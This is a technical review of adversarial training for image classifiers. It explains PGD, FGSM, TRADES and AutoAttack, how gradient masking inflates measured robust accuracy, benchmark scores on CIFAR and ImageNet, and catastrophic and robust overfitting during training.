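# The limits of adversarial training: when and why it fails to raise robust accuracy on image benchmarks

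## What adversarial training does and what scores it has reached

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that takes the colour values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker who knows an ordinary classifier's network can make it return a different label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the developer generates new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training and trains the network to label them correctly.

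Adversarial training is the main practical defence against adversarial attacks, and it partly works. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust classifiers, puts the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 99.5%. The top network on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust classifiers, classifies 93.7% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.7% when an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range.

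### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why changes this small can matter. Consider a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of which an attacker can change by at most ε. If the attacker pushes every input in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each one stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 small changes can all move the sum in the same direction. Random noise of the same size does very little, because its changes mostly cancel.

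Real networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so the same reasoning roughly applies. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph by shifting each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

A claim of robustness must specify how much the attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image entirely. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 levels on a scale of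 0 to 255. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

These budgets allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An l2 attack can use its whole budget to change a single value by half its range, which the l-infinity budget does not allow. A robustness figure therefore can't be checked unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

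### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and (x, y) is an image with its correct label, drawn from the distribution D of images the network will be given. E is the average over such pairs. The alteration δ has one entry for each colour value in the image, and S is the set of all alterations within the budget. For an l-infinity budget of 8/255, no entry of δ may exceed 8/255 in absolute value. The network's output on the altered image is f_θ(x + δ). L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label.

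The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the developer lowers the loss on the worst version of each image. If the average loss came close to zero, essentially no attack within the budget could succeed. The formula is attractive because it covers every permitted alteration, whereas earlier defences had often aimed at one known attack.

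Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging alteration of every image, then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images and updates the weights. This update might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation: if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, the gradient taken there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, since their loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima. Their evidence that the procedure works anyway was that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout their experiments.

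### One attack, step by step

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so the program has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts at a random alteration within the budget and then repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

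The gradient ∇ shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step α however large the gradient is. The projection, proj, then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its nearest edge. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which are common settings on CIFAR-10.

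In such an attack, a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 125 and the second to 127. A third step would reach 129, so the projection brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values have also moved, so the gradient at the new point may differ. The value stays at 128 as long as its gradient is positive and drops to 126 if the sign turns negative. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels, enough to cross the permitted range of 16 from any starting point. The seven steps of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used in training cover only 14, so a value that starts at one edge of the range cannot reach the other.

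The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the one-step case, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it before PGD came into use for training. It begins at the unaltered image, computes one gradient and spends the entire budget at once:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

FGSM changes the red value of 120 to 128 or 112 in one step. For a linear model such as logistic regression, this is exactly the worst alteration. For a deep network it may not be, because the slope can change direction between 120 and 128 and FGSM computes it only once. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM was a weaker attack than PGD. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples at a large budget had no robustness to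 PGD.

To check whether PGD is a strong enough attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse alterations than PGD does, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues noted that a 40-step form of PGD gives accuracies only about one percentage point (a "point" from here on) above those of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test.

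### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Many of the strongest results use a modified objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the errors a network makes under attack into two groups. Some images it gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted alteration can carry them across. The training loss they proposed, TRADES, has a term for each:

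$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second measures how much the network's prediction for the altered image differs from its prediction for the original. This term does not use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabeled images. The attack in TRADES starts from the original image plus a little random noise, because at the original image itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

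The weight β sets how much ordinary accuracy the developer trades for stability under attack, with diminishing returns as it rises. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote β as 1/λ, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at a range of weights and tested it with 20-step PGD. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack only to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 81.7%.

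The best weight also depends on the rest of the training setup. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports results for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, trained with 50 million generated images. As the weight rose from 2 to 6, its accuracy under attack hardly changed, peaking at 71.3% with a weight of 3, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. A weight of 5 or 6 copied from an older setup may therefore lower accuracy on unaltered images without improving accuracy under attack.

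### Why each iteration costs nine times as much

An ordinary training iteration takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations passed between layers. The whole iteration therefore needs about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

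Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the compute in one training iteration of TRADES with a ten-step attack, measured in forward passes. Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. The attack changes only the image, so its backward pass doesn't need weight gradients and takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Ten steps therefore take the equivalent of 20 forward passes, and the attack needs one more to get the prediction on the clean image. Computing the TRADES loss takes two forward passes, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image, and its backward pass is equivalent to about four more. The total is 27 forward passes, compared with three for an iteration of standard training.

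The attack accounts for 21 of those 27 forward passes, which is why so many people have tried to shorten it. By the same count, an iteration of training on the plain min-max objective with a one-step attack takes about five forward passes, less than twice as many as an ordinary iteration.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it labels correctly under every alteration within the budget. Since "no change" is one of the permitted alterations, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The top RobustBench entry mislabels 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with no attack and 2,629 under attack, so the attack causes 1,997 additional errors.

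Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead report the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A better attack can only lower that share, so every published robust accuracy in this field is an upper bound on the true one.

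Three image collections supply nearly all the scores:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of airplanes, cats, ships and seven other classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images spread over 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

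RobustBench uses an l-infinity perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an l2 budget of 0.5. In all of these settings, the attacker knows the full network, including its weights.

Croce and colleagues set up the leaderboard because researchers kept overestimating the robustness of their own models. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They exclude designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust, such as networks with random components. If another attack has brought a model's accuracy below its AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard also shows the lower number as the "best known" robust accuracy, so that column is the better one to quote.

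### The scores so far

The table lists results on CIFAR-10 at the l-infinity budget of 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031 that Zhang and colleagues used. The 2021 row is the network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which topped that year's leaderboard with the help of extra training images. The 2023 row is a modified network by Peng and colleagues. A name such as WideResNet-94-16 means a residual convolutional network with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width.

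| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, wide ResNet | 87.3% | 45.8% | Own 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 56.6% | Own 20-step PGD |
| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation*, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2% | 66.6% | RobustBench, best known |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues, modified WideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
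| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench, best known |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the row above | 93.6% | 73.1% (75.3% under AutoAttack alone) | RobustBench, best known |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues, vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% | Own AutoAttack run |

The scores in the first two rows come from a weaker test than the rest and would be somewhat lower under AutoAttack, so progress since 2019 is a little larger than it looks. It has still been slower than Mądry and colleagues hoped. They had kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and expected larger networks trained in a similar way to do much better on CIFAR-10 too. Seven years later, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen by 28 points, but about a quarter of the test images were still misclassified under attack.

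The highest number in the table, 75.28% under AutoAttack, overstates the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, an operator added to an already trained network. An attack better suited to MeanSparse lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel's July 2026 survey still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives only the 75.28% figure.

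The highest published score here that no later attack has lowered is therefore 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues measured themselves on their vision transformer. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's count of the leaderboard date from 2024, and a copy of the ranking from April 2026 still had the 73.71% network in first place, so the transformer had not been through the independent test. There is no particular reason to doubt the result, since AutoAttack is a public procedure with few settings to get wrong and the transformer has no unusual component like MeanSparse. Even so, 73.71% is the figure to use for claims that need an outside check. Wu and colleagues announced a gain of 3.9 points, but they compared their model with the 71.07% of 2023. The gain over the 2024 leader is 1.3 points.

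Scores are far lower on CIFAR-100. A WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) ranks first on the leaderboard, with 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. MeanSparse again scored higher at first, with 44.78% robust accuracy, but RobustBench records a drop to 42.25%, also below the network it started from. Wu and colleagues reported 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy, once more from their own AutoAttack run. Their 7-point gain in clean accuracy over the first-place model is more useful than their 1.4-point gain in robust accuracy.

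The best AutoAttack score on ImageNet in mid-2024 was 59.56%, and MeanSparse changed it by less than a tenth of a point. This score is higher than any on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet attacker has half the perturbation budget, so the comparison does not show that ImageNet is easier to defend.

A typical training run produces a model well below the best scores. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted at the 8/255 budget, the average robust accuracy was 53.4%, about 20 points below the best model. The averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 32.1% and 46.7%.

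## Checking that a measured robust accuracy is real

Developers should check that a model's measured robust accuracy is right before changing how it trains. The measured figure is the true robust accuracy plus the share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it is an upper bound. A new training method can raise either part. If accuracy under 20-step PGD rises from 50% to 53% on 10,000 test images, the network may now resist every permitted perturbation on 300 more images, or it may be as easy to fool as before, with PGD getting stuck more often.

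### How gradients come to mislead an attack

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss to decide which way to change each colour value. Gradient masking is a defect that stops this gradient from leading to adversarial examples, even though they still exist within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of defence that cause it. Some contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Others change the image or the network at random for each prediction, so the gradient from one random draw may be wrong for the next. A third kind passes the image through a long loop of repeated computation, where the product of many derivatives shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large.

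Training can also mask a network's gradients, even if the network has no unusual components. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the altered images that its own attack finds. This loss falls if the network becomes more robust, but it also falls if the weights change so that the attack finds harmless alterations.

Even the scale of a network's outputs can defeat an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explained this with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

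$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here z_i is the network's raw score for class i, p_i is the probability it gives that class, and y is the correct class. Suppose the correct class's score leads every other class's by 5. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but the lead becomes 500 and the other probabilities fall to at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. Every term in the formula is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

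Croce and Hein found that the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues depended heavily on the attack's loss function. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, but a version using a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs lowered it to 41.2%.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if an attack works properly:

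- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, although the many-step attack has more chances to improve.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, beats a white-box attack, which also has the weights.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.
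- Some accuracy remains when the attacker has no limit at all.

Tests with a large budget are especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. At an l-infinity budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network must give all of them the same label, which is correct for 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a measured accuracy of 30% at that budget means the attack has failed.

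A model can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. If its gradients vanish, for example, FGSM and PGD fail equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal the masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

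### How published defences failed

The 2018 paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had chosen. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack when used without adversarial training.

Each cause of masking needed its own attack. For operations without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real operation to compute the network's output, but uses a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. If a defence cleans up the image and changes it only slightly, the smooth function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.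 Using the smooth function for the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because it was attacking a different network.

The attacks on randomised defences averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that run a long loop, the attacks searched only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they did not need to differentiate through it.

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

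Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more published defences whose developers had already attempted such tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

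Similar failures have continued. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean a picture before classification. In 2025 work summarised in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues found that the method's apparent robustness collapsed once the attack computed gradients through the generator correctly and took enough random samples.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a compromise between running only PGD and designing a new attack for every model. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

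The first part, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step often stops improving early. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget and runs for 100 iterations. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point found so far. This catches models that look robust only because the attack used a poor step size.

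The second part, APGD-DLR, uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here r is the highest score among the wrong classes, z_y is again the score of the correct class, and s_1 and s_3 are the highest and third-highest scores of all. The attack succeeds once the numerator rises above zero. Multiplying all scores by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attack still works on networks with very large outputs. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

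FAB, the third part, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes its label, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. It follows gradients of the class scores instead of the loss, which helps against some models that mask their gradients. The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where an operation has destroyed them. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring it closer to a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries.

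Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference for that one model was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

The table gives robust accuracy for six of their CIFAR-10 models, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training. K-winners-take-all replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes.

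| Model | Original claim | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
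| K-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Adversarial interpolation appeared to beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by more than 20 points, but its robust accuracy was about 8 points lower. Improving the attack's step size did not expose the problem (APGD-CE gave an even higher figure than the original paper), but changing the attack's loss did. *Measuring the False Sense of Security (2022)* also identified masked gradients in both adversarial interpolation and feature scattering.

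Each attack fails badly on some model. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, while Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 20.4%. Square Attack was the weakest of the four on the first two networks, whose gradients are reliable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) still describes adding a gradient-free attack to the gradient-based ones as the standard remedy for gradient masking.

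### The same TRADES settings, with and without masking

The network of Mądry and colleagues gives an idea of normal results. They measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and Croce and Hein measured 44.0% under AutoAttack on a released version. FGSM missed many adversarial examples that PGD found, while AutoAttack gave an accuracy less than 2 points below PGD's. This last gap is approximate because the clean accuracies of the two versions differ by about 0.2 points.

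TRADES can produce a much larger gap. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other random choices. Two of their networks gave these results:

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
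| 10-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD-CE | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who compared the regular and unstable networks by 10-step PGD would pick the unstable one, which also has better clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, it is only about half as robust as the regular one. APGD-CE alone removes more than 9 points of the false robustness, so part of the error came from ten ordinary PGD steps being too weak. Removing the rest took Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It lowered the unstable network's accuracy almost 7 points further than the best gradient-based attack did, but was 3 points less effective than that attack on the regular network.

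Li and colleagues ran the training ten times at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if robust accuracy was at least 8 points lower under Square Attack than under 10-step PGD. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a TRADES weight of 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size they tried. With a weight of 3, all ten were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With a weight of 6, one was unstable at 128 and none at the larger sizes. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the instability at weights of 3 and 6, but not at 1.

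Lowering the TRADES weight to recover clean accuracy can make the PGD score unreliable. CIFAR-100 was more prone to this problem than CIFAR-10, so these counts may not hold for other datasets or for training with millions of generated images.

The likely cause is that the TRADES attack pushes the predictions for clean and altered images apart, while training pulls them together, and neither step uses the correct label. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network's loss surface so jagged that the attack fails. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

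Li and colleagues detected the change during training with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

Here x^k is the image at the end of a k-step attack. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise if the slope at that point held across the whole permitted range. A large value means the attack has not converged. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped sharply while the usual validation score, accuracy under 10-step PGD, barely moved. FOSC can't detect every kind of masking, since it is also zero when the gradient is zero.

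Some unstable runs recovered on their own. For the others, Li and colleagues recommended changing the settings, training again, or adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passed a threshold.

### MeanSparse and the need for an adaptive attack

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did for MeanSparse, the operator that briefly seemed to improve the best CIFAR-10 network. MeanSparse changes the features (the intermediate values passed between layers) of an already trained network. Features produced by the same filter form a channel, and MeanSparse computes each channel's average over the training images. It replaces features close to that average with the average itself and leaves the rest unchanged. The idea is that small deviations from the average contain little information about the correct class but much of the attacker's perturbation.

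The operator also removes information that the attack uses. A small change to a feature near the average doesn't change the output, so the gradient with respect to that feature is zero. A larger change could still push the feature out of the flattened range and affect the label, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

According to RobustBench, the attack that lowered the MeanSparse scores combined both versions of APGD with BPDA, which avoids this problem by replacing the operator's gradient with a more useful one. On CIFAR-10, an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the base network became a loss of 0.61. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows an apparent gain of 2.11 points becoming a loss of 0.42. These results leave no good evidence that the operator makes either network more robust.

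A similar component does not always mask gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes a network with soft thresholding, which sets small values to zero and shrinks larger ones. The network's robustness stayed stable when the attack used BPDA. The paper also compared the program's gradients with estimates made by slightly changing the input, and they agreed closely. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program computes the gradient correctly. In the flat part of an operator like MeanSparse, both methods would correctly return zero.

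Running AutoAttack for longer can also show that a measured robust accuracy is too high. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled the number of APGD steps and added restarts in tests of several defences that act only at prediction time. Robust accuracy fell by about 9 points for SODEF and barely changed for the others.

Testing a model requires an adaptive attack whenever the model contains thresholds, randomness, image cleaning or a loop that runs during prediction. RobustBench bars optimisation loops and random components, and invites outside attacks on the models it accepts, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, further attacks usually lower the accuracy measured by AutoAttack by less. A later attack, MALT, lowered the score of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference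 of one test image.

### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and a model that fails one needs a better attack before anyone changes its training.

1. Confirm the norm and budget, and make sure the program applies the budget to the original colour values. Many programs divide these values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, before passing them to the network. Applying 8/255 after that division gives the attacker only about a quarter of the intended budget.
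2. Run FGSM, 10-step PGD and a much longer PGD with several step sizes and random starts. Accuracy should fall and then level off.
3. Raise the l-infinity budget to 128/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be no higher than 10%.
4. Run Square Attack on about a thousand images. If it clearly beats PGD, the gradients are probably masked.
5. Run the full AutoAttack on the final network and look at the result of each part. A score 3 to 5 points below that of a short PGD attack is common, whereas a gap of 10 points or more calls for an explanation.
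6. Attack any unusual component directly, using BPDA for thresholds and averaged gradients for randomness.
7. For TRADES, repeat the training with several seeds, especially if the weight is below 6 or the batches are small.
8. Check that any published score used for comparison also comes from AutoAttack or a stronger test. If it does, and the new model is still well behind, the training itself is the next place to look.

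## Collapse and overfitting during training

When AutoAttack confirms that a network is weak, the cause may be visible in the network's training curves as catastrophic overfitting or robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting happens in training with a one-step attack. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops from its peak to almost zero, sometimes in less than one epoch (a single pass through the training images). Robust overfitting is slower and also affects training with multi-step attacks. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines for many epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

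The training loss can keep falling during both collapse and overfitting. To detect them, the developer has to run ten-step PGD after each epoch on a few hundred training images and a few hundred held-out ones.

| What to look at | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | Usually one step | Any number of steps |
| Speed | A few iterations to an epoch | Many epochs, usually after a cut in the learning rate |
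| PGD accuracy on training images | Near zero | Keeps rising |
| PGD accuracy on held-out images | Near zero | Falls, typically by several points |

PGD accuracy on training images distinguishes catastrophic collapse from robust overfitting. After a collapse, the network can't resist PGD even on its training images. In robust overfitting, PGD accuracy stays high on those images but falls on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust overfitting can also occur in FGSM training, so a one-step run that avoids collapse may still lose robust accuracy on new images later.

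### How a network learns to defeat a single step

FGSM applies the full perturbation budget in one step, so the attacked training images never include smaller perturbations. The network can therefore lower its training loss through a form of gradient masking, distorting the loss surface so that the single step no longer produces an effective attack.

A simple approximation shows how much bending this takes. Let g be the loss gradient at the original image, s the sign of each entry in g, and t the distance that the attack moves each colour value. If the slope falls steadily along the way, at a rate k, the loss is

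$$L(x+ts)\approx L(x)+t\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,t^2$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The loss peaks at t = ‖g‖₁/k and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak lies less than halfway across the budget, FGSM overshoots it and produces an image that is easier to classify than the original. Suppose the peak is at 3 levels and the budget is 8. FGSM jumps to 8, where the loss is lower than on the unaltered image, while PGD with steps of 2 can stay close to the peak.

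The same formula explains why larger budgets make the collapse more likely. If the loss peaks at 5 levels, an FGSM step of 8 levels still raises the loss, but a step of 16 levels lowers it. Slight curvature that is harmless at 8/255 can therefore make the training attack fail at 16/255.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, counted the training images on which the attack step lowered the loss, and called them abnormal adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 run at 16/255, there were a few from early on. Their number rose 19-fold in the ninth epoch and by the tenth was about 66 times its earlier level. During the ninth epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 iterations.

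Lin attributes the collapse to a feedback loop in which training on an abnormal example strengthens the bend that produced it, and a stronger bend produces more abnormal examples. Lin tested this by leaving the abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The loop may well explain why the collapse is so fast, but something else must bend the surface initially.

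Lin also found that the bending was worst in the network's early layers. At the collapse, the loss became very sensitive to small changes in those layers' weights, and the layers' largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled. As Lin removed more randomly chosen weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network, accuracy under FGSM fell from 26% to 6%, while accuracy under PGD rose slightly. Removing the largest 10% of those layers' weights instead raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. The early layers evidently produce much of the resistance to FGSM, but the small recovery under PGD suggests that the network had little real robustness.

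### Keeping one-step training from collapsing

Lin credits Wong and colleagues with identifying the collapse in 2020 and proposing early stopping and a version of FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget. Their attack then moves each colour value by 1.25 times the budget and brings any value that leaves the permitted range back to its edge. At a budget of 8 levels, a value starts between −8 and +8 relative to the original. If its gradient is positive, it moves up by 10 and ends between +2 and +8. Training now covers some intermediate values, although about five values in eight still end at the edge.

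A random start prevented collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 when Lin trained a PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, but not at 12/255. It also failed at 8/255 with the larger WideResNet-34, and in results Lin cites for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. One-step training that works on a small network may therefore collapse on a larger one at the same perturbation budget.

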